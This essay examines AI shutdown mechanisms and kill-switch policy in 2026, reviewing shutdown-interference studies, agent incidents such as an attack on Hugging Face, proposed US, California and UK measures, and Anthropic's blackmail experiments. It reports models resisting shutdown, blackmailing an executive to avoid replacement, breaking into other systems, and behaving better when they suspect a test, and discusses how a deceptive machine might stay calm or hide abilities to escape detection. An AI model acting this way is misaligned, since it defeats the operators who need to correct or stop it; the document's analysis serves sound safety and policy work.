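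A machine that switched itself off immediately would be useless, so Conitzer makes switching off difficult. The machine runs inside two sandboxes, one within the other. The inner one is fairly weak, and an easy-to-use shutdown button sits between them. A machine that cannot get out of the inner sandbox turns to its second goal, helping people. A machine more capable than its designers intended gets out, presses the button and stops.

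The designers would have to ensure that any dangerous ability also gives the machine a quick way to reach the shutdown button. For example, if they worry that it might gain unrestricted internet access, they could set up a website that shuts it down when it visits. If they worry that it might manipulate people, they could give it puzzles about what people are thinking and let it press the button if it solves them. The puzzles would have to be easier than manipulating anyone.

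Conitzer admits that the plan is far from foolproof. A machine whose goal is to be off might shut itself down in a destructive way, or start other AI systems first to make sure it stays off. It might also delay the shutdown while it makes the world more favourable to its plan. If its goal were only to press the button, it might find a way to do so without shutting down. Training might also give it a different goal from the one its designers specified.

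He then lists what must be true for the plan to prevent anyone from creating a dangerous machine. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level that is already enough to reach the button. Developers must test a machine between these two levels before they build a stronger one, so abilities must not jump too far at once. The tested machine must press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger machines.

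The last condition may be the hardest to meet. A company whose new system keeps switching itself off has a commercial reason to make the button harder to reach and try again, and each such change would weaken the safeguard. Another risk is that people come to depend on a system that has worked well for years, and it might then discover a way to switch itself off.

Conitzer offers the idea as an addition to other safety measures. It would be little help to operators who already suspect their machine, because they would have to train it further to give it a new goal and then trust that the training had worked.

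### What tests have found

In tests, some models have interfered with instructions to shut down. In what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive study, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen leading models. Each model was told to complete a task, then received notice partway through that it was about to be shut down. It had no instructions on whether completing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority.

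Unclear instructions may explain much of the result. When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to comply with a shutdown, interference fell to 0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2 per cent for its o3 model, though it remained at 72 per cent for xAI's Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its interference to 2 per cent. Thorstad also cites Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who explained to three leading models exactly what complying would involve and found that all three stopped interfering.

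Interference also disappeared when the DeepMind researchers told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A machine trying to preserve itself should resist that more than a brief interruption, so this result suggests that the models were trying to finish their task. Some worry remains, because the argument from goals relies on that same motive, and because a machine may also keep running if it misunderstands an instruction.

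*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) addressed some of this ambiguity by inserting requests to stop into recordings of programming work and giving seven models a way to check that a request came from an authorised operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in recorded conversations with software developers. Outside judges found the conversations harder to recognise as tests than the programming tasks, which matters because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

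The researchers also ran tests without the means of checking, and others in which they hid an unauthorised request to stop in the data a model was reading. The correct response to the hidden request was to ignore it. The table gives results for the set of tasks with the highest rate of non-compliance.

| Model | Did not comply, could check the request | Did not comply, could not check | Stopped for an unauthorised request |
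|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

With no way to verify requests to stop, Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones and almost all of the unauthorised ones. Gemini obeyed nearly all the genuine requests but also most of the unauthorised ones. Some apparent resistance may therefore be reasonable caution, because an outsider can easily disrupt a model that obeys any instruction to stop.

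Caution cannot explain every case, because in the developer conversations about 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had checked the request and confirmed that it was genuine. The reasons models gave included putting the task first and being nearly finished. One model received a warning that it had almost used up its budget and should stop, but took this as a reason to hurry. Biyani and colleagues note that these stated reasons may not be what caused the behaviour.

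Models that failed to comply in these tests usually postponed the shutdown, refused it or carried on with the work, which is much milder than disabling a switch. But the low rates of noncompliance may not hold for a model that is hiding something, and even at those rates, an agent that receives many requests to stop could ignore a few.

### A breaker outside the machine's reach

All these requests depended on the model reading them and then stopping. Opening a circuit breaker by hand stops the processors whether or not the machine would have agreed, as long as the breaker cuts the backup supply as well as the grid. The machine's goals then matter no more than MuZero's, provided that it cannot affect the breaker. That rules out a breaker that software can close again, or one that opens only after a monitoring program on the same machine approves.

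In terms of the off-switch game, such a breaker removes the robot's option of disabling the switch, but the robot can still act without waiting for permission. A machine with working network links can act before anyone reaches the breaker, and opening the breaker does not stop copies running elsewhere.

The person at the breaker also has to decide when to open it, often using information from the machine. Thornley's list of ways to prevent a shutdown includes hiding bad behaviour, making misleading arguments, and offering promises or threats, none of which requires access to the electrical equipment. If the robot in the earlier example could make every plan look good, the person would always let it continue. Deferring would then be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, the same as acting without asking. The robot would get the same result as if it had disabled the switch, even though the switch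 still worked.

People may also fail to switch off a dangerous machine even when it does not deceive them. Conitzer points out that they may find it hard to judge whether an AI system is dangerous, or may be tempted to keep it running because it is useful. Switching the machine off may not end its influence, either. He considers a machine that runs in complete isolation, whose operators look at its results only after they have shut it down. He warns that it might have designed those results to trick them into turning it back on outside its sandbox.

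## Whether people would order a shutdown in time

Before a circuit breaker can stop a machine, people have to notice that something is wrong, trace it to a particular system, decide to stop that system and carry out the decision. Each step adds delay, and a system with working network links can keep acting throughout. The laws that US politicians proposed in 2026 mostly concern the decision, but in that year's incidents much of the time passed before people had noticed the problem and traced it to a system.

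### Noticing and attributing

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but according to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that OpenAI announced the finding the next day.

For at least four days, the victim knew about the attack, but OpenAI, which could stop the agents, had not worked out that they were responsible. Even an official with unlimited power to order a shutdown would not have known which company to call. OpenAI found out a week after the attack ended.

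Another incident took far longer to discover. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later. Even a switch that worked within a second would not have helped during those weeks, because nobody at the company knew of a reason to use it.

The known cases may also understate the delay, because nobody can measure it for incidents that remain undiscovered. However, the UK's AI Security Institute contained its own July incident within about an hour of discovering it. The institute was running the evaluation and knew whose agents they were, which suggests that people can act quickly once they have noticed a problem and identified its source.

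People may find it harder to notice that a shutdown is needed as AI systems improve. Nat Purser, whose institute wants mandatory audits of leading AI developers, says of AI systems in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". FindLaw asks how anyone would know if AI systems became very good at concealing their capabilities. Legal rules on concealment do not solve this problem, because they can be applied only after someone discovers the concealment.

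Reporting deadlines also can't make a company notice an incident sooner. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident, while the advisers behind California's proposals want to cut the state's deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The federal deadline would run from when the company became aware of the incident. In the Medicare case, a deadline like that would not have started until August. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after tracing it, faster than either deadline would require. Faster reports help officials and other companies respond, but only better monitoring detects incidents sooner.

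#### An exercise in attribution

RAND's exercises tested how senior officials might respond when they do not know who is behind an attack. Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times. Each time, participants played the most senior members of the National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed the attack on China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or somebody else. Confronting China would be dangerous if the attack came from an American company's runaway agents, and ordering that company to shut down its model would achieve nothing if the attack came from China. Participants therefore considered it very important to identify the attacker quickly.

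Many of them thought current capabilities would be insufficient. They said that if a rogue agent really was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so widely. They wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan to be in place before a crisis.

An exercise cannot show what a real government would do, and this one began with an attack that had already spread around the world. But officials would also have trouble working out who or what was behind a smaller attack, as the four days in July show. One way to reduce this problem is to ask several companies to check or pause their own agents while the investigation continues. A brief pause is much easier to reverse than a confrontation with another country.

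### Deciding when people rely on the system

In June 2026 a US government export-control order led Anthropic to disable its leading models, Mythos and Fable, for all users. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, especially abroad, but Anthropic's domestic customers also lost access. The government did not cut off electricity, and the company stopped serving the models without destroying them. The suspension had probably ended by October, when Biyani and colleagues published shutdown tests that included Fable 5.

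Colgan and colleagues doubted that officials could lawfully cut a data centre's power in time. In the June case, the government took a quicker route by giving the developer a legal order, and the developer complied. But this was an easy case, because everyone knew which company ran the models, and the company was willing and able to stop them. The order is also little evidence of whether officials would recognise a system that had escaped its operators.

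Suspending a model harms everyone who relies on it, including people who have nothing to do with the reason for the suspension. Gary Barlet, of the security company Illumio, warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that workflows "could be disrupted overnight" if a model became unavailable. He thinks a kill switch could itself cause economic harm if officials used it too readily or without clear standards. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, expects smaller companies to suffer more because they are likely to depend on the same few models.

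The usual reply is that customers can prepare, as Barlet and Guccione both recommend. A company would list which models it uses, which of its essential processes depend on them and what it would use instead, and would avoid relying on a single provider. Providers could help through the safe fallback arrangements described earlier. This works well if one model goes offline and a rival's model can do the same job, but less well if an order covers several leading models or if thousands of customers move to the same substitute at the same time.

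Dependence on the computer can delay the decision to shut it down, because an official who expects a shutdown to interrupt hospitals or payments will reasonably want to be more certain before ordering it.

### Who would have the power to decide

The table lists the main measures that politicians and officials proposed or considered in 2026. By early December, none had created a legal power to order a shutdown.

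| Measure | Who would decide on a shutdown | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security by order | In committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | The company | One senator blocked fast passage on 16 September |
| California recommendations | The state, if a company refuses to act | Not binding; legislators can propose bills from 7 December |
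| Kill switch in the UK | Not settled | The government rejected calls for one in September |
| UK cyber security centre's guidance | The organisation using the agents | Published in August as guidance, not law |

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. According to Anadolu Agency, the government would have no shutdown button and no direct access to developers' servers. The company would have to carry out the order.

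The bill covers an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It also applies only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It exempts systems that an organisation provides only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

These limits spare small businesses but leave gaps. The mid-sized company in Colgan and colleagues' scenario would probably earn too little from its modified model for the bill to apply. The original developer might earn enough, but could not stop the modified version. The Secretary could narrow this gap, because the bill lets the department update the definitions every year and requires it to consider how companies make model weights available.

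According to the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary could give an emergency order after determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
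- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its weights.

The Secretary has to find that an incident "has occurred", which is a serious limitation if the incident is one that kills people. The other triggers could apply before the system has done much harm. But they require officials to establish what the system concealed or what goal it was pursuing, which is much harder to prove than deaths or financial losses.

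The last trigger is also very broad. AI agents often do things that nobody intended, and the trigger, read literally, might cover an agent that rewrote the wrong file. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objects to giving the government such a power at all. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls a mandated switch over information technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused" and raises concerns about free speech.

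To guard against abuse, the bill requires that an order be proportionate to the incident and that the Secretary explain it to Congress. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and can take the order to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order stays in force during reconsideration, and if the Secretary doesn't answer the request within five days, it counts as refused. A government acting in bad faith could therefore keep a model offline for days before a court looked at the case. Narrowing the triggers would address Thierer's objection better than speeding up the appeal, since an appeal that suspended the order would make the power useless in an emergency.

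The June suspension also weakens the case for having no such law, because the government caused that shutdown under export controls. A shutdown law could at least set rules for when officials may order a shutdown and when they must end it, though the bill contains little about ending one.

#### Milder measures first

The bill would require the Secretary to consider making companies have a range of responses ready, so that in an emergency they would not have to choose between doing nothing and a full shutdown. A company could slow the model, reduce its computing power, restrict who may use it or disable one of its capabilities. In more serious cases, it could suspend the model or shut it down. The Secretary would also have to consider whether any of these steps might disrupt critical infrastructure.

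A simple calculation could help officials decide sooner whether to order a shutdown. Let *p* be the probability that they have identified the right model, *L* the further damage that stopping it would prevent if they have, and *C* the cost of stopping it. An order is worth giving if *pL* is greater than *C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. For example, if stopping the right model would prevent another $100 million of damage, and switching off the suspected model would cost its users $30 million, the order is worth giving when officials are more than 30 per cent sure that they have the right model.

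If officials suspend only the suspicious accounts, the cost might be $100,000. Even if this prevents only a tenth of the damage, or $10 million, they need to be just 1 per cent sure. These numbers are invented, and in a real emergency nobody would know *L* very well, but officials could reasonably order a mild measure while investigators were still working out who was responsible, then order stronger ones as the evidence improved. The bill makes this needlessly hard by requiring a finding that an incident has occurred before the Secretary can order anything.

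#### Records and penalties

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did), notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would then check that it had done so through audits, telemetry or inspections.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. A company that barely met the bill's revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so each day of defiance could cost it two weeks' revenue. A company that earned $50 billion a year from its system would make $20 million in under four hours, so the fine might cost it less than the shutdown, although the Attorney General could also take the case to court.

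An exception for technical defects could weaken the duty to have a working switch. A defect is not a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a fault found in a drill, but it would also seem to excuse a company that first discovered the fault when it tried to stop a dangerous system.

#### The exclusion of tests

The Hugging Face attack prompted the bill, but Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* says the attack would probably not have triggered it. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults), and OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal evaluation.

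A lawyer could argue the opposite, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken into another company's systems have left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could reply that the evaluation was still a structured test, even though it went badly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others.

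It makes sense to exclude tests from incident reporting, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to find it and might look less hard if they had to report every discovery. An exclusion that ended as soon as a system affected anyone outside the test would serve the same purpose and would still make the July attack reportable.

The present wording also affects the operators in the opening case. A machine that hid its abilities only during tests would fall within the exclusion. A sudden failure at ordinary work might count as concealment, but only if the Secretary first decided that the machine was hiding an ability rather than making a mistake.

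#### The bill's prospects

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress does not, he will have to reintroduce it. He will then be in a stronger position, because in January he joins the Democratic leadership and his party takes control of both chambers.

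President Trump may still refuse to sign a bill mandating kill switches. AP reports that he has resisted anything that could hinder the AI industry, and that the accord he signed with AI companies in September relies largely on voluntary measures. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so they would need many Republican votes. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring finds support for mandatory kill switches in both parties but considers the timing and scope of any law uncertain.

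#### Leaving the button to the company

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States, but the company would decide when to use it. Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate on 16 September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked the request. The Senate therefore did not vote on the bill's merits. Representative Tom Kean introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House eight days later.

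Paul feared that an open-ended kill-switch requirement could cover ordinary products, and asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed that a committee study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay. Congress could probably address Paul's concern by limiting the requirement to the most expensive systems, as Lieu's bill does.

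A company can act faster than a government department because it sees its own monitoring data first and does not have to consult two other officials. Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use Lieu's bill to solve a cyber intrusion immediately. But a company may hesitate because it has a financial interest in leaving the system on. Lawsuits could reduce that interest. CalMatters reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. A government order would still be useful if a company hesitated anyway, and Lieu's bill would leave companies free to act without waiting for one.

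Critics also worry that attackers would target a switch. Reason cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its supporters abandoned partly because it might have created a single point of failure. Under Lieu's bill, each company would control its own mechanism, so nobody could stop every system at once. But an intruder who gained control of one company's mechanism could still interrupt everything that relied on that company's models. The unauthorised requests in Biyani and colleagues' tests suggest that companies would need to verify each shutdown instruction without delaying genuine ones too long.

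### California's proposals

California may legislate before Congress does. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that he returned to the idea on 18 September 2026 with an executive order. The order told officials to work with experts on possible changes to state law, but it did not require anyone to install a switch. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) adds that the officials had to report by 16 November on whether a mandatory switch was feasible.

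The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. An order would take effect at once, though developers could ask a court to suspend it. The state's emergency office would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance.

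This proposal would let officials act earlier than the federal bill would, because they could respond to a serious risk without first finding that an incident had occurred. It also requires stronger evidence and specifies when an order must end, which both help prevent misuse. But proving that a catastrophe is imminent is harder than proving that one has happened, and a cautious official might wait too long for compelling evidence.

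In the September order, the governor also asked for reporting rules that would cover loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). California could therefore require a report on the kind of test the federal bill leaves out.

The recommendations have no legal force until legislators act on them, and the state has no such shutdown power now. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra says he will work quickly with the legislature to create one. A separate federal bill on leading AI models, the FRONTIER Act, could complicate this. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas that include incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since described a version that would keep more protective state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that she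 had not published the text.

### The British refusal

The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. Hale (2026) gives the main argument in the title *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US*. A British switch would not protect the country from systems that American companies build. Thierer makes a similar point about the United States, saying that "American law does not govern Chinese systems", and he fears that strict rules would put American developers at a disadvantage.

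No national law can stop a model running in another country. But foreign models also run on computers in Britain, and British organisations use them as agents. A government could require a way to stop those, whoever built the model. The coordinated response Vermeer hopes for would also need each country to have its own shutdown procedure.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued guidance in August on emergency controls for organisations that use AI agents. A hospital or bank could follow it without a government order, even if the American developer did nothing. However, the guidance is voluntary, so it relies on organisations choosing to prepare.

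### Carrying out the decision

In a July survey by the software company Kiteworks, cited by ITPro, 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in drawing attention to such gaps, and an organisation without a tested method may still have one that works. But staff who have never tried to stop an agent will probably be slower when they have to.

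Proposed laws focus less on this step, as Colgan and colleagues also found. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down a system, but the government's standards for doing so would be voluntary, and officials would have up to 180 days after enactment to publish them. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the US standards institute develop methods for controlling AI agents. Those methods could help with the practical details, but standards take time to write and longer to adopt.

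Charlotte Wilson, of the security company Check Point, points out that AI now runs on phones and laptops as well as in data centres, so people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down. This should be manageable for a commercial model that runs only on its developer's servers. An organisation that has installed dozens of agents from different suppliers could find it much harder, and would benefit from already having the inventory Guccione recommends when it needs to stop one.

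A law that required a kill switch without checking whether it worked could make matters worse. Thierer warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies only meet the government's minimum instead of competing to be safer. Guccione agrees that a kill switch alone would not make AI secure, but sees value in a minimum that every leading developer must meet. He also thinks it would let customers rely on controls they can verify rather than on companies' promises.

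That benefit depends on someone verifying the switch. Under Lieu's bill, officials would check that a company had carried out an emergency order, but by then a faulty switch would already have failed. California's September order proposed that an independent organisation keep verifying the switch, and the November recommendations would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut them down. These proposals are a much better answer to Thierer's objection because the switch would be tested before an emergency.

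The verifiers would also have to be independent in practice. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The state's advisers suggest that officials might assign auditors to companies, so that an auditor would not risk its next contract by reporting a faulty switch. A convincing test would have to stop a model that customers were using, because a switch that works on an idle copy may not work across several busy data centres. The company could move those customers to another model first, which would also test its fallback plan.

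## What a machine's response to a shutdown reveals

A shutdown drill on a model in ordinary use can show whether the switch works. Shutting down a suspect machine can also help show whether it is a deceiver, meaning a machine that conceals its abilities or aims, but only if a deceiver and a harmless machine would respond differently. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability of a response from a deceiver by its probability from a harmless machine. A response that is five times as probable from a deceiver has a ratio of 5. A ratio of 1 means that the response is equally probable from either machine, so operators can't use it to distinguish them.

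### Silence after an unannounced power cut

If the operators cut all the power without warning, including the backup supply, a deceptive machine, a harmless one and an ordinary desktop computer will all go silent. The probability of silence is 1 in each case, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Operators who thought there was a 10 per cent chance of deception before the cut should still think so afterwards.

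Operators could learn more from how the machine behaved before they cut the power. Logs might show, for example, that an agent had been looking up the maintenance schedule when its task gave it no reason to. But the operators could have read those logs without cutting the power, and doing so erases any evidence that was only in working memory.

A restart by itself reveals little, because it reloads the same model. It could be informative if the machine can detect that it was off, perhaps from its saved notes, and then behaves differently.

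The operators can also look for changes elsewhere. An unknown program on a rented server is much more likely to become active minutes after the machine stops if the machine was hiding something. But ordinary backup systems also start when a machine fails, so the operators need a list of those beforehand.

### Announcing the shutdown first

Warning a machine before switching it off gives it a chance to respond. In an example with invented figures, the operators initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that their machine is a deceiver, and they tell it that they will switch it off in an hour. A deceiver would stay calm with probability 0.95 and a harmless machine with probability 0.99. Any other response counts as a protest.

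Imagine 1,000 machines in this position, of which 100 are deceivers and 900 are harmless:

| Response | Deceivers | Harmless machines | Chance that a machine responding this way is a deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 95 | 891 | 95 in 986, or about 9.6% |
| Protest | 5 | 9 | 5 in 14, or about 36% |

A calm response lowers the suspicion by less than half a percentage point. A protest raises it much more, since its likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.01, or 5. The operators start with odds of 1 to 9 and multiply by 5, which gives 5 to 9, so the machine is still more likely to be harmless than not. Only 14 of the 1,000 machines protest, so the operators should expect the test to change their suspicion very little.

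The result depends heavily on how often harmless machines protest. If they do so 5 per cent of the time, perhaps because they imitate human stories about computers that plead for their lives, the ratio is 1 and a protest should not change the operators' suspicion. If they protest 20 per cent of the time, a protest lowers the suspicion to about 2.7 per cent, because a deceiver would be less likely to protest than a harmless machine.

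Repeating the test may not help much, because a machine that stays calm out of patience in one test will probably do so in the next, especially after a restart that brings back the same model. Ten calm responses would reduce the suspicion to about 7 per cent if they were independent, but ten from a patient machine might give the operators little more evidence than one.

### Why a dangerous machine might stay calm

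A machine may be unable to resist a shutdown. If it can only write text, the most it can do is output objections, and if the operators have already cut its cables, it cannot get help from outside.

A machine may also read a message about shutting down a particular server without realizing that the message is about itself, even if it would have resisted had it understood.

In the example, a protest more than triples the operators' suspicion, while staying calm slightly reduces it. A deceptive machine capable enough to work this out has a reason to wait, particularly if it expects the operators to turn it back on. If its weights also exist on other computers, losing one copy may make little difference to its plans.

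Finally, the machine may recognise that the threat is a test. It then has nothing to gain by resisting, so its lack of resistance shows only how it behaves when people are examining it. Similarly, when a model stops because its instructions tell it to, as most did in the shutdown tests described earlier, this shows mainly that it follows instructions.

A machine that understands more is less likely to stay silent because it missed the threat of a shutdown, but more likely to do so because it recognises a test or sees the value of waiting. Protests might therefore be most common among machines of middling ability, which understand the threat but not how a protest will look to their operators.

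### Why a harmless machine might protest

A machine can resist a shutdown without being intelligent or afraid. For example, a word processor may delay a shutdown by prompting the user to save a document. Its programmers added the prompt to keep users from losing work.

Language models can protest much more convincingly, but they learned to write from human text. That text includes many stories in which a machine begs not to die, and a plea is a natural way to continue such a story.

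Developers can also train a model to protest being shut down. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. They learned to argue against replacement by pointing to practical losses, such as unfinished work and accumulated context. The researchers then tested them in 36 new scenarios, in which a second model asked the questions and a third scored each conversation for self-preservation from 1 to 10. In one scenario, a user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, and the model kept recommending that it stay available during a move to a new system. The conversation scored 8, which counted as clear self-advocacy but not as refusal or deception. An operator who didn't know about this training might well take the model's arguments for a wish to survive.

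The effect of threatening a model with permanent shutdown is also hard to interpret. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Palisade Research found more resistance when it told models they would never run again, and called this survival behaviour. But in the Google DeepMind tests described earlier, models stopped interfering when they faced a similar threat. This conflict is a reason to doubt that resistance directly measures a stable aim, though it doesn't rule out some such aim, because the tests differed in other ways.

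If a model sends a threatening email, its operators should stop it, even if it is acting out a story. Knowing its motive helps them predict what it will do next, because a role may end when the prompt is reworded, while a stable aim would persist.

### Models threatened with replacement

The best-known experiments on this subject date from June 2025. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes simulated companies in which a model monitored staff email and could send messages without human approval. It learned from the emails that the company would replace it later that day, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The researchers then counted how often the model tried to blackmail him without being told to.

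In the main version, the model also had a goal, promoting American interests, that clashed with the company's new direction. The researchers ran this version 100 times on each of 16 models. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The rate was much lower for some others, including GPT-4o at 15 per cent and Qwen3-235B at 9 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick never used blackmail with the original prompt, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12 per cent.

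The researchers also tested the threat and the goal separately, and either one alone was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models. No model misbehaved in the control version, where emails made it clear that the company would keep the model and the model had no conflicting goal. The threat therefore affected what models did, which an observer could not learn from a protest without a comparison.

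#### When the model thought the scenario was real

In another experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. According to a researcher whom thezvi quotes in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, it blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded it was being tested.

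If the same held for the operators' machine, operators who staged a threat would badly underestimate its response to a real one. But the researchers did not control in which runs the model called the scenario real, so some other feature of its reasoning may have led it both to that conclusion and to blackmail. Its written conclusion also may not have caused its behaviour.

Changing what a model is told gives better evidence of cause. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) did this in a similar blackmail scenario, using a version of the open model Qwen that they had trained to accept statements in its prompt as facts. Without any added statement, the model blackmailed the executive in 13 of 120 runs. When they added that the mailbox was a real company account, it did so in 8, 13 or 20 runs, depending on where the statement appeared in the prompt.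 They saw no clear effect. The model had rarely mentioned a test without the statement (in 5 of 120 runs), so there may have been little suspicion to remove.

The original Qwen model resorted to blackmail in 121 of 240 runs. After it was trained to accept facts, it did so in only 33 of 240. Because unrelated training changed the rate so much, the original rate is harder to interpret as a measure of how strongly the model wished to survive.

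#### The objection that the scenarios were contrived

The researchers deliberately left the models few choices. The emails implied that honest persuasion had already failed and that nobody else could intervene in time. The researchers acknowledged that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" (Fortune, 2025). The programmer Simon Willison notes that they also admitted the prompts put many important pieces of information right next to each other. A model might treat the affair as a clue that it was supposed to use.

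These are serious objections to using the percentages as forecasts. The researchers knew of no such case in real use, and said that models preferred ethical ways to reach their goals when any were available. But they designed the scenarios to test whether safety training had reliably prevented the behaviour, and found that it had not.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025 in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Three of the team rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property in question and would apply outside the laboratory. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of self-preservation. They based this on two studies, including the blackmail experiments. Role-playing and instruction-following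 could still explain the behaviour in both. The models sometimes justified their behaviour by their value to the company rather than by any interest of their own.

More importantly for operators with a suspect machine, both studies used a sudden crisis and did not test for quieter forms of self-preservation, such as concealing an ability or taking precautions long before a threat, so a machine that passed both tests could still be doing what its operators suspect.

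Newer models do better on the original scenarios. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) say in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on them. That progress may reflect a real change in how its models behave, or the models may have come to recognise a famous test. The blackmail rate alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

### How often models recognise a test

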